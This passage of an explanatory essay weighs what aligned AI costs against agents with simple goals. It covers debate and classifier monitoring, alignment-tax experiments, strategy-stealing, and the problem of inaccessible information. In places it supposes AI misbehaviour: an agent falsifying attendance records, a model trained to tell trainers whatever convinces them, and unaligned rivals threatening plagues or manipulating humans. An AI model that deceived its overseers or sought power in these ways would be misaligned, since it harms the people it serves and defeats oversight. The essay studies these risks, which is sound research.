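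It also requires stable arguments, meaning that small errors in the separate claims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the conclusion is fairly stable. A mathematical proof is much less stable because every step matters. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability after three new authors found an error in the main theorem.

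If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects the prover's answer even when that answer is right. The estimator can still win against false arguments, so this makes the method less useful but no less safe. The clinic would see more plans wrongly refused. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. It requires a prover that can answer every smaller question it raises, and training that settles on the right strategies.

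Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can rely on having two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They propose checking a single model when the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements change. In their most efficient version, which assumes that the prover can't break standard cryptography, the judge needs about 1/ε answers from people. If the schedule would still be the right choice after changing any 1% of the judgements behind it, the judge needs on the order of 100 answers, however long the argument is.

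They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient check of a single model works for every computation. If the result depends on each of 10,000 human judgements, and the judge can't infer any of them from the others, the judge has to check them all. This lower bound on checking doesn't rest on an unproved assumption. It doesn't apply to debate, where running a second model saves the judge that work, or to results that stay the same when a few judgements are wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that results based on human judgement should have this tolerance, since people make mistakes anyway.

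### Larger agents and simpler goals

A classifier of fixed size takes up a smaller share of total computation as the main model grows. If the main model used ten times as much computation per token, the 2025 classifiers' overhead would fall from 23.7% to about 2.4%. But a fixed classifier may not remain good enough. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, and the larger ones detected more harmful content at the same rate of wrong refusals. If classifiers have to grow in proportion to the main model, their share stays the same.

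The probe takes a smaller share of the computation in wider models, even though it has more of the model's activations to read. The probe's computation grows with the number of layers times their width, while the model's grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of their width. Doubling the width therefore halves the probe's share, which is already only about 0.0007% for Gemma 3 27B. Most of the remaining overhead comes from the larger classifier and depends on how many exchanges the probe passes on to it.

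In debate, the judge's share of the work shrinks quickly as arguments get longer, because an argument a thousand times as long adds only about ten bits to what the judge has to read. The second debater still has to follow the whole argument to find a mistake, so its share doesn't shrink. Debate therefore limits the human attention needed as agents grow, but at least doubles the computation for every argument it covers.

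Whether the slot-filling agent needs the same checks depends on what its owner wants. An owner who cares only about attendance can count patients, and perhaps compare a few records with the waiting room to check that the agent hasn't falsified them. A hospital that also cares about patients has to check the agent for harm, because nothing in the agent's goal prevents harm. Likewise, a public chatbot may need screening for chemical weapons whether its goal is to book appointments or to give good advice.

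A check that both agents need reduces the ratio between their computation. If the check takes 500 units per timetable, the care agent uses 11,500 units and the slot-filling agent 1,500, so the ratio is 7.7 instead of 11. If only the care agent needs the check, the ratio rises to 11.5. The slot-filling agent may also fail the check more often. If one in three of its timetables passes and nine in ten of the care agent's do, the slot-filling agent needs three checks per decision on average and the care agent 1.1. Even if finding another candidate takes no extra computation, the slot-filling agent then uses 2,500 units per decision, and the ratio falls to about 4.6.

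## What alignment training costs in capability

Unlike a check that runs alongside an agent, training an agent to behave as people intend changes the agent itself and may make it worse at other things. If training the care agent to reassure patients made it worse at arithmetic, the clinic would get worse timetables from the same computation. AI developers count losses like this as part of the "alignment tax".

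Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, used "alignment tax" for any disadvantage that comes from aligning an AI system. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), he described three kinds. A performance tax is ability that the aligned model lacks compared with an unaligned one. A development tax is the money and effort spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, pay for human feedback and the computation that reward models use in training. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, and having an aligned version ready.

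Development taxes are mostly one-time costs. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model made by training GPT-3 on human feedback, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. Most of that effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so its share of the total development cost falls as models grow.

The delay from alignment work can also shrink. This work took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, his team could do it in three months by reusing data and code. He expected reuse to stop working once models did tasks that people struggle to evaluate, since those would need new methods. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

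A performance tax is different because it would affect the clinic at every decision. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic discussed such performance losses in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported small losses for InstructGPT. According to Leike, the first version did worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and mixing pretraining text back into the training removed most of the loss. He added that alignment training sometimes raises test scores, which makes the tax negative.

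### How much ability models lose

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the performance tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterward, and researchers usually measure it this way.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to align models during pretraining instead of afterwards. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and made about 1% of the text synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of such situations. On questions related to the documents, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%.

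After further training as assistants, the model without the added documents averaged 49% on seven general tests. The model trained on them throughout pretraining averaged 45%, and two models trained on them only near the end averaged 47%. On reasoning about everyday objects, the 45% model scored 55%, compared with 66% for the model without the documents, but both scored 62% on following instructions.

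These differences may not all come from alignment. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and can't say how much scores vary by chance. Other researchers had tuned the original training text to raise scores on several of these tests, so adding almost any other text might lower them. Tice and colleagues trained a model on a similar quantity of documents about AI systems behaving badly, which would be a useful control, but their main table of test scores doesn't include it.

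The loss can depend heavily on the task. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. Yuan repeated the training eight times with different random seeds and tested the model on questions about company filings. The table gives average accuracy.

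| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Write a structured request to a software tool | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% |

Most of the preferred answers were long pieces of analysis, whereas the sorting task requires only a label. After training, the model sometimes invented its own labels, such as one about total revenues in 2023. Yuan suggests that performance drops most on tasks whose format is least like the preferred answers, but three tasks are too few to establish this. The drop in sorting accuracy also varied a lot across the eight runs, with final accuracy between 49% and 77%.

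Part of an apparent loss in capability can come from the scoring. Midway through training, measured accuracy on the extraction task fell to 62% because the model had begun to write "1" where the scorer expected "Item 1". When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 99%.

Two models can also respond differently to the same training. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds a small layer to existing models and trains it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. At run time, a user can adjust the strength of alignment by mixing the model's predictions with and without this layer. The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems and on a test of truthfulness. A strength of 1 is the normal result of training, and 2 exaggerates it.

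| Strength | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Llama 8B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, truthfulness | Llama 8B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 57.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | 77.8% | 60.1% | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 60.7% | 58.4% | 56.9% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 54.7% | 61.1% | 61.1% |

At normal strength, the Qwen model lost almost ten points in mathematics and the Llama model gained almost four. Both became more truthful.

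Zhu and colleagues also traced one loss to the preference data, which contained only single questions. The Qwen model's score for answering follow-up questions fell from 7.0 out of 10 to 6.7 at normal strength and 5.6 at double strength. When they gave a Qwen model an extra round of training on longer conversations first, it scored 7.4 at normal strength and 7.1 at double.

Alignment can reduce a model's accuracy, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that it also makes models overconfident, so that they are right less often than their stated probabilities imply. This would matter to an agent comparing a 90% chance of attendance with a 60% chance. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after alignment recovered much of the loss, and some averaged models were more accurate than either original. Developers need to average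 the parameters only once, and the resulting model takes no more computation to run.

### When alignment and ability conflict

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why alignment training reduces some abilities and not others. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in certain other directions improves particular abilities. Alignment training can move the point at most a distance B.

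For a single ability, the result depends on the angle α between its direction and the safety direction. Young defines the tax rate as

τ = cos²α,

and the largest gain in safety that leaves the ability unchanged is

B·√(1 − τ).

At a right angle, τ is 0, so the model can become as safe as the training allows without losing any capability. When τ is 0.25, it can get 87% of that safety gain without losing capability, and when τ is 0.9, it can get only 32%.

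Young describes a rate near 1 as the hard case, in which any gain in safety reduces ability by almost as much. By these formulas, that is true only if the two directions are opposed. A high rate can also mean a large gain in ability, because squaring the cosine removes its sign. For example, angles of 60° and 120° both give a rate of 0.25, but if the training pushes as hard as it can towards safety, ability rises by half of B at 60° and falls by half of B at 120°.

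Young also predicts how the rate changes as models get wider. If the overlaps between unrelated abilities are random, then approximately

τ = τ₀ + m′/d,

where m′ is the number of abilities that have nothing to do with safety but overlap with it because the model has limited room. With 100 such abilities, the second term is 2.4% for a model with d = 4,096 and half that for one twice as wide. It doesn't shrink if the number of abilities grows in proportion to the width.

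The first term, τ₀, stays the same at any size because it comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which relies on the same understanding of a reader's beliefs and emotions as manipulation does. The care agent would face this overlap whenever it encouraged a nervous patient to come in.

Young reports no experiments but proposes measuring the alignment tax on each task across models of different sizes to see where it levels off. Some existing results fit the theory. Niu and colleagues restricted safety training to directions that a model's abilities don't depend on, and performance fell by less than 1% on most tests, with exceptions in mathematics and programming. Young concedes that many other theories would fit these results equally well.

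The theory also takes the safety direction as given, so it leaves out the work of finding out what people want. The formulas don't require the direction to represent safety or any other human value, so the same calculation would apply to a direction that represents filling appointment slots.

### Getting worse at predicting people

The most worrying loss for the care agent would be in predicting how patients behave, since it judges timetables partly by forecasting their reactions. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well models predict people's decisions. They used 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model with only pretraining and an aligned version from the same developer. The models read the record of a game up to the point where a real person had to make a decision, such as whether to accept an offer.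 Shapira and colleagues then compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible decisions with what people did.

The table counts the pairs in which each version predicted better. The first row covers 10,050 decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. A pair can count once in that row for each kind of game.

| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
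|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues think alignment teaches models to expect behaviour that people approve of. People often do roughly what a textbook recommends in a single decision, but over several rounds they bluff, hold grudges and repay favours. In the bargaining games, the aligned models led the base models by 61 to 32 in the first round but trailed them by 82 to 4 from the second round on. The base models' advantage in bargaining also grew with model size.

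Because the aligned models did better in some settings, Shapira and colleagues argue that these models still have the relevant knowledge but no longer express it. Prompts didn't bring that knowledge out. The base models still won 100 of 106 comparisons when the researchers told both the base and aligned models to play a selfish person.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, give a mathematical reason for the loss. Suppose a model already predicts perfectly how often people give each answer. Preference training changes those frequencies so that

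new frequency ∝ human frequency × exp(λ·r),

where r is how much people like the answer and λ is the strength of the training. Unless people like all the answers equally, any λ other than zero makes the predictions worse.

Suppose 70% of patients complain when a clinic postpones an appointment and 30% accept politely. If raters prefer the polite reply by one unit of r and λ is 1, the model now assigns a 54% probability to a polite reply. With λ at −1, which rewards complaints, it assigns only 14%. Both predictions are less accurate than the original 30%.

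Yuan and colleagues tested this by training two models on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. The models were worse at predicting new human answers when the training answers were weighted by their votes than when all were weighted equally. Reversing the weights or assigning the same weights at random also made the models worse. The damage therefore came from weighting the answers unequally, whether or not the weights favoured answers people liked.

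The clinic could avoid much of this by using two models, a base model to forecast what patients will do and an aligned one to decide how to respond. A second model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Each forecast would still run only one model, so it wouldn't need more computation. Yuan and colleagues also found that training a model directly on human answers restored more of its resemblance to people than describing a person in the prompt did.

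A slot-filling agent needs accurate forecasts of attendance too. If its developers built it on an aligned chatbot, it would inherit the same bias.

### Turning lost points into computation

A ten-point loss on a test can't go into the cost model directly. Leike proposed converting it into the extra computation the aligned model needs at run time to regain its old score. If the model needs T% more, the tax is T%, and the overhead ratio is 1 + T/100. A model that always has to write two answers and send the better one has a tax of 100%.

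Leike also gives the example of a model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks, and puts its tax at 40%. That figure is right if the model writes four new answers after a failed first attempt. If the first attempt is one of the four, the tax is 30%.

None of the experiments described above reports such a figure, but the Qwen model's mathematics scores allow an estimate. The model has to get from 72.7% back to 82.2%. Suppose a program can check answers with negligible computation, and second attempts at failed problems succeed 72.7% of the time, the same rate as first attempts. The model then needs to retry about half of its failures, which takes 13% more computation. But the problems it fails are probably harder than average, so it would need more attempts, and it may never solve some of them.

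If checking an answer took ten times as much computation as writing it, as in the clinic example, recovering the same ten points would raise the model's total computation by about 490%. The model would have to send about 48% of its answers to the judge, including many that were already right. A hard-to-specify goal can therefore increase the computation needed to restore lost ability, even if it doesn't cause a larger loss.

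Some capability losses take very little computation to repair. In Yuan's sorting task, 10.6% of the final answers didn't begin with a valid label, which a program can detect instantly. But another 25.8% gave a valid label for the wrong category, and the same program would miss those.

The conversion can also favour the aligned model. Leike reports that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so by this measure the InstructGPT model used less than a hundredth as much computation per token. However, GPT-3 had never learned to follow instructions, and training it to follow simple, checkable ones might have produced part of the same gain.

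### The missing comparison with simple goals

These experiments mostly compare an aligned model with one that hasn't had the same alignment training. For the clinic, that is like comparing the care agent with an agent that nobody has trained to run a clinic. But the slot-filling agent has also been trained, and may have lost other abilities as a result. To find the overhead of a hard-to-specify goal, researchers would have to subtract the slot-filling agent's loss from the care agent's.

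Some evidence suggests it could be large. Yuan's model lost 30 points on the sorting task after learning to prefer detailed answers and correctly chosen tools, preferences that have little to do with human values. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on short solutions to mathematics problems. Brevity is about as easy to check as filled slots, since a program only has to count tokens. The model's average answer on a competition for strong school students shrank from about 10,600 tokens to 600, and its accuracy fell from 52% to 11%. Much of that loss probably came from the model using less computation on each problem, so it isn't a clean measure of damaged ability either.

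*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) comes closer to comparing different goals. It reports that every kind of training after pretraining made models less like people, including training for reasoning, which often uses answers that a program can check. The gap between base models and their trained versions is also wider in newer models. This suggests that the care agent's developers couldn't avoid the problem by choosing a simpler goal. The findings don't establish which kind of goal does more damage, because developers often train reasoning models on human preferences too.

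Yuan and colleagues' random weights are the best control among these experiments. The weights represented no goal, yet models trained with them became at least as bad at predicting people as models trained on real preferences. For this one ability, then, the loss seems to depend on how strongly training favours some answers rather than on how hard it would be to specify why.

In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of one base model, rewarding one for results that a program can check and the other for results that people have to judge. They would also have to match the strength of the training, since the Qwen model's loss in mathematics rose from about 4 points to 17 as the strength increased from 0.5 to 2. They would then give both copies tests that neither had trained for and measure how much extra computation each needed to match the base model. If training for good care lowered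 scores by three points and training to fill slots lowered them by four, the care agent would have the smaller alignment tax.

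## Can the cost be postponed, and does it matter in competition

The care agent may be able to postpone its extra computation. Money, trained staff, spare rooms and a reputation for honesty would help a clinic under almost any account of good care. The agent could spend its first years building these up, judge its plans by how much they add, and leave the harder question of what patients need until later. An agent's flexible influence consists of the resources and options it can use for any goal.

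Postponement matters most when agents compete. Suppose the care agent and the slot-filling agent run rival clinics with equal computing budgets. The care agent uses 11,000 units per timetable and the slot-filling agent uses 1,000, so the slot-filling agent can make eleven timetables for each one the care agent makes. It might drive the care agent out of business before the care agent has served anybody well. If the care agent can put off the judging until its position is secure, both agents use 1,000 units per timetable during the contest. The care agent uses the other 10,000 afterward, when no rival can take advantage of the extra computation.

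### Influence first, values later

Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, set out in 2019, is a general version of this idea. Under this assumption, for anything an unaligned AI (one that pursues goals people don't share) could do to influence the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

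The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same winning plan. Christiano imagines an aligned AI that uses the same planning procedure an unaligned AI would have used, but puts the money in a different bank account.

If the assumption holds, a majority keeps its share. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, and by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI. Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor, whose theorems are narrower. One applies only to a very particular kind of game, and another only to a coalition of a certain size that already knows the other players' strategies.

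Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considered the alignment problem the most important. If developers can build only AI that tries to make paperclips, then building a very intelligent AI is a good strategy only for people who want paperclips. Several of the other failures arise because human values are complicated.

An aligned AI can keep its goal short by referring to a person, as in "do what this patient wants". But that description stays short only while the patient is there to ask. An agent with such a goal has to keep people alive, and a rival that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague. As a last resort, the aligned AI could put some humans in cold storage and revive them later. Christiano thinks this would work but that most people would hate a world where it was necessary. Machines also depend on complicated infrastructure,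 so the rival might turn out to be more vulnerable.

A rival could also leave the person alive and change what they want. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano expects them to find that harder to accept than physical isolation. Some values may be easier to spread. If it is easier to convince people to "maximise the complexity of the universe" than to pursue something subtle, those who hold the simple ideology can use a strategy of persuasion that those with subtler values can't copy.

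Simple goals may make cooperation easier too. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants staples can write down a compromise, such as giving equal weight to each, and build a single successor to pursue it. People who gather resources before deciding how to use them instead need an institution to govern what they own together, though Christiano expects existing kinds of governance to be good enough.

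Moral objections to certain methods rule out other strategies. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% can't make the same threat, because they want the world to survive. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a lot about AI risk, suggested in a comment that the best way to gain resources might involve computations that suffer, which a humane agent would refuse to run. People also spend resources on the present. If the unaligned AI spent all of its 1% on influencing the future and humans spent a tenth of their 99%, the AI would supply about 9% of the resources spent on influencing the future.

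Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough for people to act as if it were and then study the exceptions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the essay, found it persuasive evidence that the assumption is mostly false. A majority can also stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it, an option the symmetry argument leaves out. Most of these failures would remain even if computation were free, so an agent that postponed all its judging could still be at a disadvantage.

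### A trillionth of the speed

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman estimated how much an extreme form of postponement would cost. Two neighbouring civilisations begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Both use self-replicating probes, which travel to a star, build more probes from what they find there and send those further out. The calculation goes as follows:

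1. Every probe needs AI software, star maps and a large store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes. (An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.)
2. A Eudaimonian probe also carries instructions to start creating good lives once colonisation is over. These add perhaps one part in a billion to the stored data, or a gigabyte for every exabyte.
3. The rest of the probe could exceed the data store by orders of magnitude in mass and construction time, so the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion.
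4. While the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians travel 9,999,999,999.99.

The Eudaimonians end up 0.01 light-years behind, about 0.2% of the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. Shulman points out that random differences in the spacing of stars, or in damage from meteorites and supernovae, would matter far more. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If the instructions took up a thousandth of the storage instead of a billionth, the lag would be 10,000 light-years, or a tenth of the width of the Milky Way, after a journey 100,000 times that width.

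This depends on the race having an end. In an infinite universe full of unclaimed stars, faster probes would eventually surround even slightly slower ones and take almost everything beyond them. Over a trillion trillion light-years of travel, a lag of one part in a trillion grows to a trillion light-years. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so probes can only reach those within some billions of light-years.

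Shulman also assumes that the instructions survive copying. Living things accumulate mutations, but computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which makes a meaningful change many orders of magnitude less likely.

The Locusts might try to gain speed by wasting resources, for example by dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets with a tiny chance of reaching the frontier. Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians should do the same early on, when a little extra speed wins a lot of territory, and stop as the universe fills up. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that this would work for a civilisation that began with a large share of the frontier, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming a probe to be patient is easier than finding a patient human.

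Another commenter was less optimistic, arguing that colonists would have to defend the systems they captured and might need all their resources to do so. Somebody would also have to fund probes whose eventual purpose would not benefit their builders. Shulman thought that interstellar distances would help defenders, and that a project to spread for its own sake would attract even less enthusiasm than one that promised something people value.

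The estimate of one part in a billion measures the length of the goal, which is the care agent's smallest problem. Shulman's probes can score every plan by speed and distance without evaluating human lives on the way, so f in the cost model is zero until the race is over. Their instructions could even leave out human values and tell them to obey orders that arrive later, behind the frontier.

Evaluation becomes necessary again if people care about what happens during the journey. The less optimistic commenter asked whether the probes might be sentient and suffer something like starvation when they ran out of energy. Shulman replied that a probe is mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so even very unhappy probes wouldn't change the total much. The commenter conceded that they had probably been somewhat too pessimistic.

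### Protecting some people and asking them later

A probe that obeys later orders has to recognise genuine ones, and an enemy could try to forge them. Wei Dai raised this kind of security problem in a comment on Taylor's post about "messy" AI, meaning AI that developers find through training or brute-force search rather than build from well-understood principles. The post compared two views on whether people could align such systems and keep them competitive, meaning nearly as efficient as any other AI that people could build.

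Dai doubted that alignment to complex human values "comes for free". An AI with complicated values is more complicated, so it takes more resources to design, program, maintain and keep secure. It might have a human controller at its core, or a long process for working out what people would want, and an attacker can interfere with either more easily than with the goal of a paperclip maximiser. Developers also have to preserve those values each time they improve the system.

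The last of these computations recurs. If the clinic upgrades the care agent's software every 10,000 decisions, and each upgrade takes a million units of testing to confirm that the agent still cares about the right things, the testing adds 100 units per decision, or 10% of the slot-filling agent's total per decision. The care agent would need this testing even while it postponed every judgement about patients.

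In the same discussion, Christiano accepted that building an aligned system would take some extra work and asked how that overhead grows. He wasn't sure whether it would be 1,000%, 10% or 0.1%. He guessed that the overhead is sublinear, so that it becomes a smaller share of the total as systems grow. For example, if aligning a system that takes C units of work to build required √C extra units, the overhead would be 1% at 10,000 units and 0.01% at 100 million. He also considered linear overhead, which stays at the same percentage, quite plausible.

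Taylor then asked Dai to consider an AI that does the following:

1. It puts a group of humans in a secure box with food and housing.
2. It acquires as much power as it can while keeping the box intact.
3. After 100 years, it asks the humans what to do next.

The humans wouldn't have to know their values by then, since they could settle some questions and leave the rest for another century. Taylor asked whether such an AI would be much less efficient than a paperclip maximiser. The AI's interim goal is almost purely to gather flexible influence, and it needs hardly any information about human values at the start.

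Dai first objected that ten thousand of the wisest people alive might give a reasonable answer after a century in the box, but everyone left outside would put their resources into other AI projects, so the AI would begin with a small share of the world's power. Christiano thought the people inside could meet a much lower standard than Dai supposed, because they need only make some progress towards becoming wiser without losing their values.

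They also disagreed about security. Dai expected other AIs to attack the box, for instance by getting a manipulative message to the people inside, and thought attack was generally easier than defence. Somebody would also have to define "secure" well enough to cover a century of unforeseeable technology. Christiano replied that guarding the box is no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware, and that the AI could refuse to pass messages in. Dai pointed out that an AI, unlike a box of living people, can copy itself, check the copies against one another, spread out over great distances and move to sturdier machines. Christiano answered that the same protections would apply to the people once they could run as software.

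Dai and Christiano made less progress on coalitions. Dai expected AIs to merge into larger ones with combined goals, because merging avoids duplicated work and size probably has advantages. An AI whose goal is "whatever the people in the box decide" has no utility function that its partners can evaluate today, so it might have to rewrite its goal badly or be left out. Christiano suggested a simple workaround in which two AIs with equal influence build a joint successor that gathers resources for both, and later flip a coin to decide which one gets to use them.

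Dai objected that a coin flip is much worse for some agents than for others. If the winner gets 99% of the resources and the loser keeps 1%, an agent that values each extra unit equally would consider the flip as good as a guaranteed half. For an agent whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, it is worth only a guaranteed 10%. Human values are probably partly like the second agent's, since most people would rather be sure of a good future than gamble it for one twice as large. Christiano replied that the alternative to a deal may be a gamble anyway, because an agent that doesn't mind risk can keep betting until it either loses everything or is strong enough to win a war.

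Dai also worried about delay, because an aligned AI would have to wait for slow humans to decide how it may safely merge or improve itself, while unaligned AIs would have no reason to wait. Another commenter questioned whether unaligned AIs would be faster, since an AI that emerges from training may have values that are just as hard for it to work out.

The same commenter thought that the AI might not be able to carry out the final step of Taylor's plan. If the humans discover new principles after a century of thought, an AI built without understanding them may be unable to follow an instruction that relies on them. An agent that postpones settling its values therefore has to remain able to adopt new ones, and Millidge expects that kind of runtime flexibility to take a lot of computation.

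### Knowing whether a position is good

An agent that gathers influence first still has to know how much it has. A bank balance is easy to check, but the clinic's position also depends on whether its best doctor is about to leave, whether patients trust it, and whether its new supplier is honest. In 2020 Christiano described this kind of difficulty as one of inaccessible information.

Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that provides something checkable also happens to provide it. For example, a model trained to forecast tomorrow might also forecast next year correctly. All other information is inaccessible. Developers can train a model to predict what a person will say, because they can wait and hear it. The model may represent the person's thoughts to make the prediction, but nobody can check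 a report of those thoughts, so training can't directly reward an accurate one.

Alex Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, illustrates the problem by imagining a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a model to predict where the planets will appear. The model is accurate, and they would like it to explain what makes the planets move. They can reward it for correct positions and for short, plausible explanations, but they can't reward it for the true explanation, because they don't know it. Training may produce a model that writes whatever its trainers will find convincing.

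This problem remains in more capable models. Christiano compared a model that reports what it knows with one that works out which answer will get the highest score. The second model can use all the same knowledge, so it does at least as well as the honest one on any test its trainers can devise. It may also be simpler, because it doesn't need a way to translate its internal picture of Alice into words.

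Christiano illustrated why this matters in competition by imagining a company that makes every decision with A/B tests, which compare two options by a result that is easy to measure. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its software would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, its research would stop, and it would end up unable to hire and in trouble with regulators. An AI that gathers only the kinds of influence people can check might similarly lose to one that takes the whole situation into account.

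This is a serious problem for postponement, which was meant to replace "which timetable is best for patients?" with an easier question about resources. The agent actually has to answer "which plan would leave us in a good position next year?", and a plan can look good on every available measure while it gives away a secret, alienates an ally or runs up a hidden debt. Competitors also have a motive to hide such harms. In the cost model, part of v remains during the contest, because the agent still has to judge its own position.

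Dai had raised a similar worry a year earlier, using chess as an example. Someone playing against a superhuman program may know that its pieces are on better squares without knowing what to do about it. Their only remedy is to hand every move to a program of their own that plays directly to win. When Dai asked whether the 2020 argument had the same source, Christiano agreed. What people would want in the short term, after thinking it over, depends on how good their situation really is, and that may be inaccessible.

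Agents with simple goals might have the same trouble, since the slot-filling agent also needs loyal doctors and honest suppliers. Even so, Christiano argues, people do well only if AI can plan for one particular thing, human flourishing, while they are in danger if it can plan for any ambitious long-term goal that benefits from power. Suppose there are 20 such goals and each has an independent 5% chance of being accessible. The chance that at least one is accessible is then 64%. Real goals aren't independent, since a method that made one accessible would probably help with others, so the true gap between 5% and the chance for at least one could be much smaller.

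The slot-filling agent also gets feedback that the care agent lacks. If it ruins the clinic's reputation, attendance eventually falls and its own score drops, so it can learn to value reputation from a long enough record. A care agent that postpones working out its values can learn in the same way from lost income or lost staff, but it gets no such signal when it damages something that matters only under its eventual goal, such as patients' ability to say freely what they want.

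A general measure of flexible influence would reduce the difficulty. One commenter suggested averaging how well an agent could achieve each of many possible goals from its current position. Suppose a clinic can spend its savings on a scanner, after which it could score 9, 1 and 2 on three possible goals, or keep the cash and score 6 on each. The averages are 4 and 6, so the clinic has greater flexible influence if it keeps the cash. But most of these scores would have to be estimated, because nobody can observe how well the clinic would do at goals it never pursues. Christiano agreed that having such a measure would be progress, but added that it would leave out some things that matter, such as whether people are still thinking clearly and free from manipulation.

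Flint concludes that the problem lies in how developers build AI. They define a huge range of possible models, set up a test, and search for a model that scores well on it. A factory that made chopsticks this way would produce random shapes in one building and grade them in another. Engineers instead design aeroplanes and microwave ovens from an understanding of how they work. Flint would like developers to build more of AI that way, so that people could inspect a model to see whether it is honest.

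Christiano replied that search is badly outperforming design in AI, and that there is no history of competitive designs to learn from. Design might catch up once AI systems do the designing. Until then, developers who insisted on understanding their system would probably have a weaker one than rivals who didn't, and that difference would itself be an overhead. Design may not be enough either, since another commenter, who studies AI with a hand-written and readable learning algorithm, still found the problem of inaccessible information very hard, because part of what such a system knows after reading a book is in a form that nobody designed.

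### Values that lose even when alignment works

All these difficulties might disappear if developers learned to point AI at any goal they liked. In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what disadvantages would remain. Carlsmith separates the extra difficulty of directing AI at something as hard to measure as goodness from disadvantages that come from the content of good values. The care agent's ten-unit judge is an example of the first kind. If the agent refuses to lie to a patient even when a lie would fill a slot, it has the second kind of disadvantage, which a faster judge wouldn't remove.

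Carlsmith also distinguishes contests that leave everybody worse off from contests that favour one side. In an arms race, all the parties would prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to make and keep an agreement. But some agents might want the contest for its own sake. Carlsmith's example is a "locust-like" value system that, like Shulman's Locusts, cares only about growing and consuming resources. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would agree to a truce because it would rather keep the galaxy and make paperclips, but an agent with locust-like values has nothing to gain from one.

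Shulman answered that good agents can burn resources too, as long as the early gains are worth it. That works only if something is left at the end. If the fastest strategy consumes everything it reaches, agents who want to use the resources for anything, including paperclips, have to choose between speed and having something left to use. How much speed an agent can gain by burning resources is a question about physics, on which Carlsmith claims no expertise.

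Other disadvantages on Carlsmith's list are closer to the care agent's situation. Good agents may have to spend resources protecting frail biological humans and guarding against gradual changes in their own values, while other agents don't. Agents that don't stop to reflect may act sooner, even if they would have regretted their actions on reflection. But some of what people value may survive without putting an agent at a disadvantage. For example, if any intelligent agent that models itself is conscious, competition wouldn't remove consciousness.

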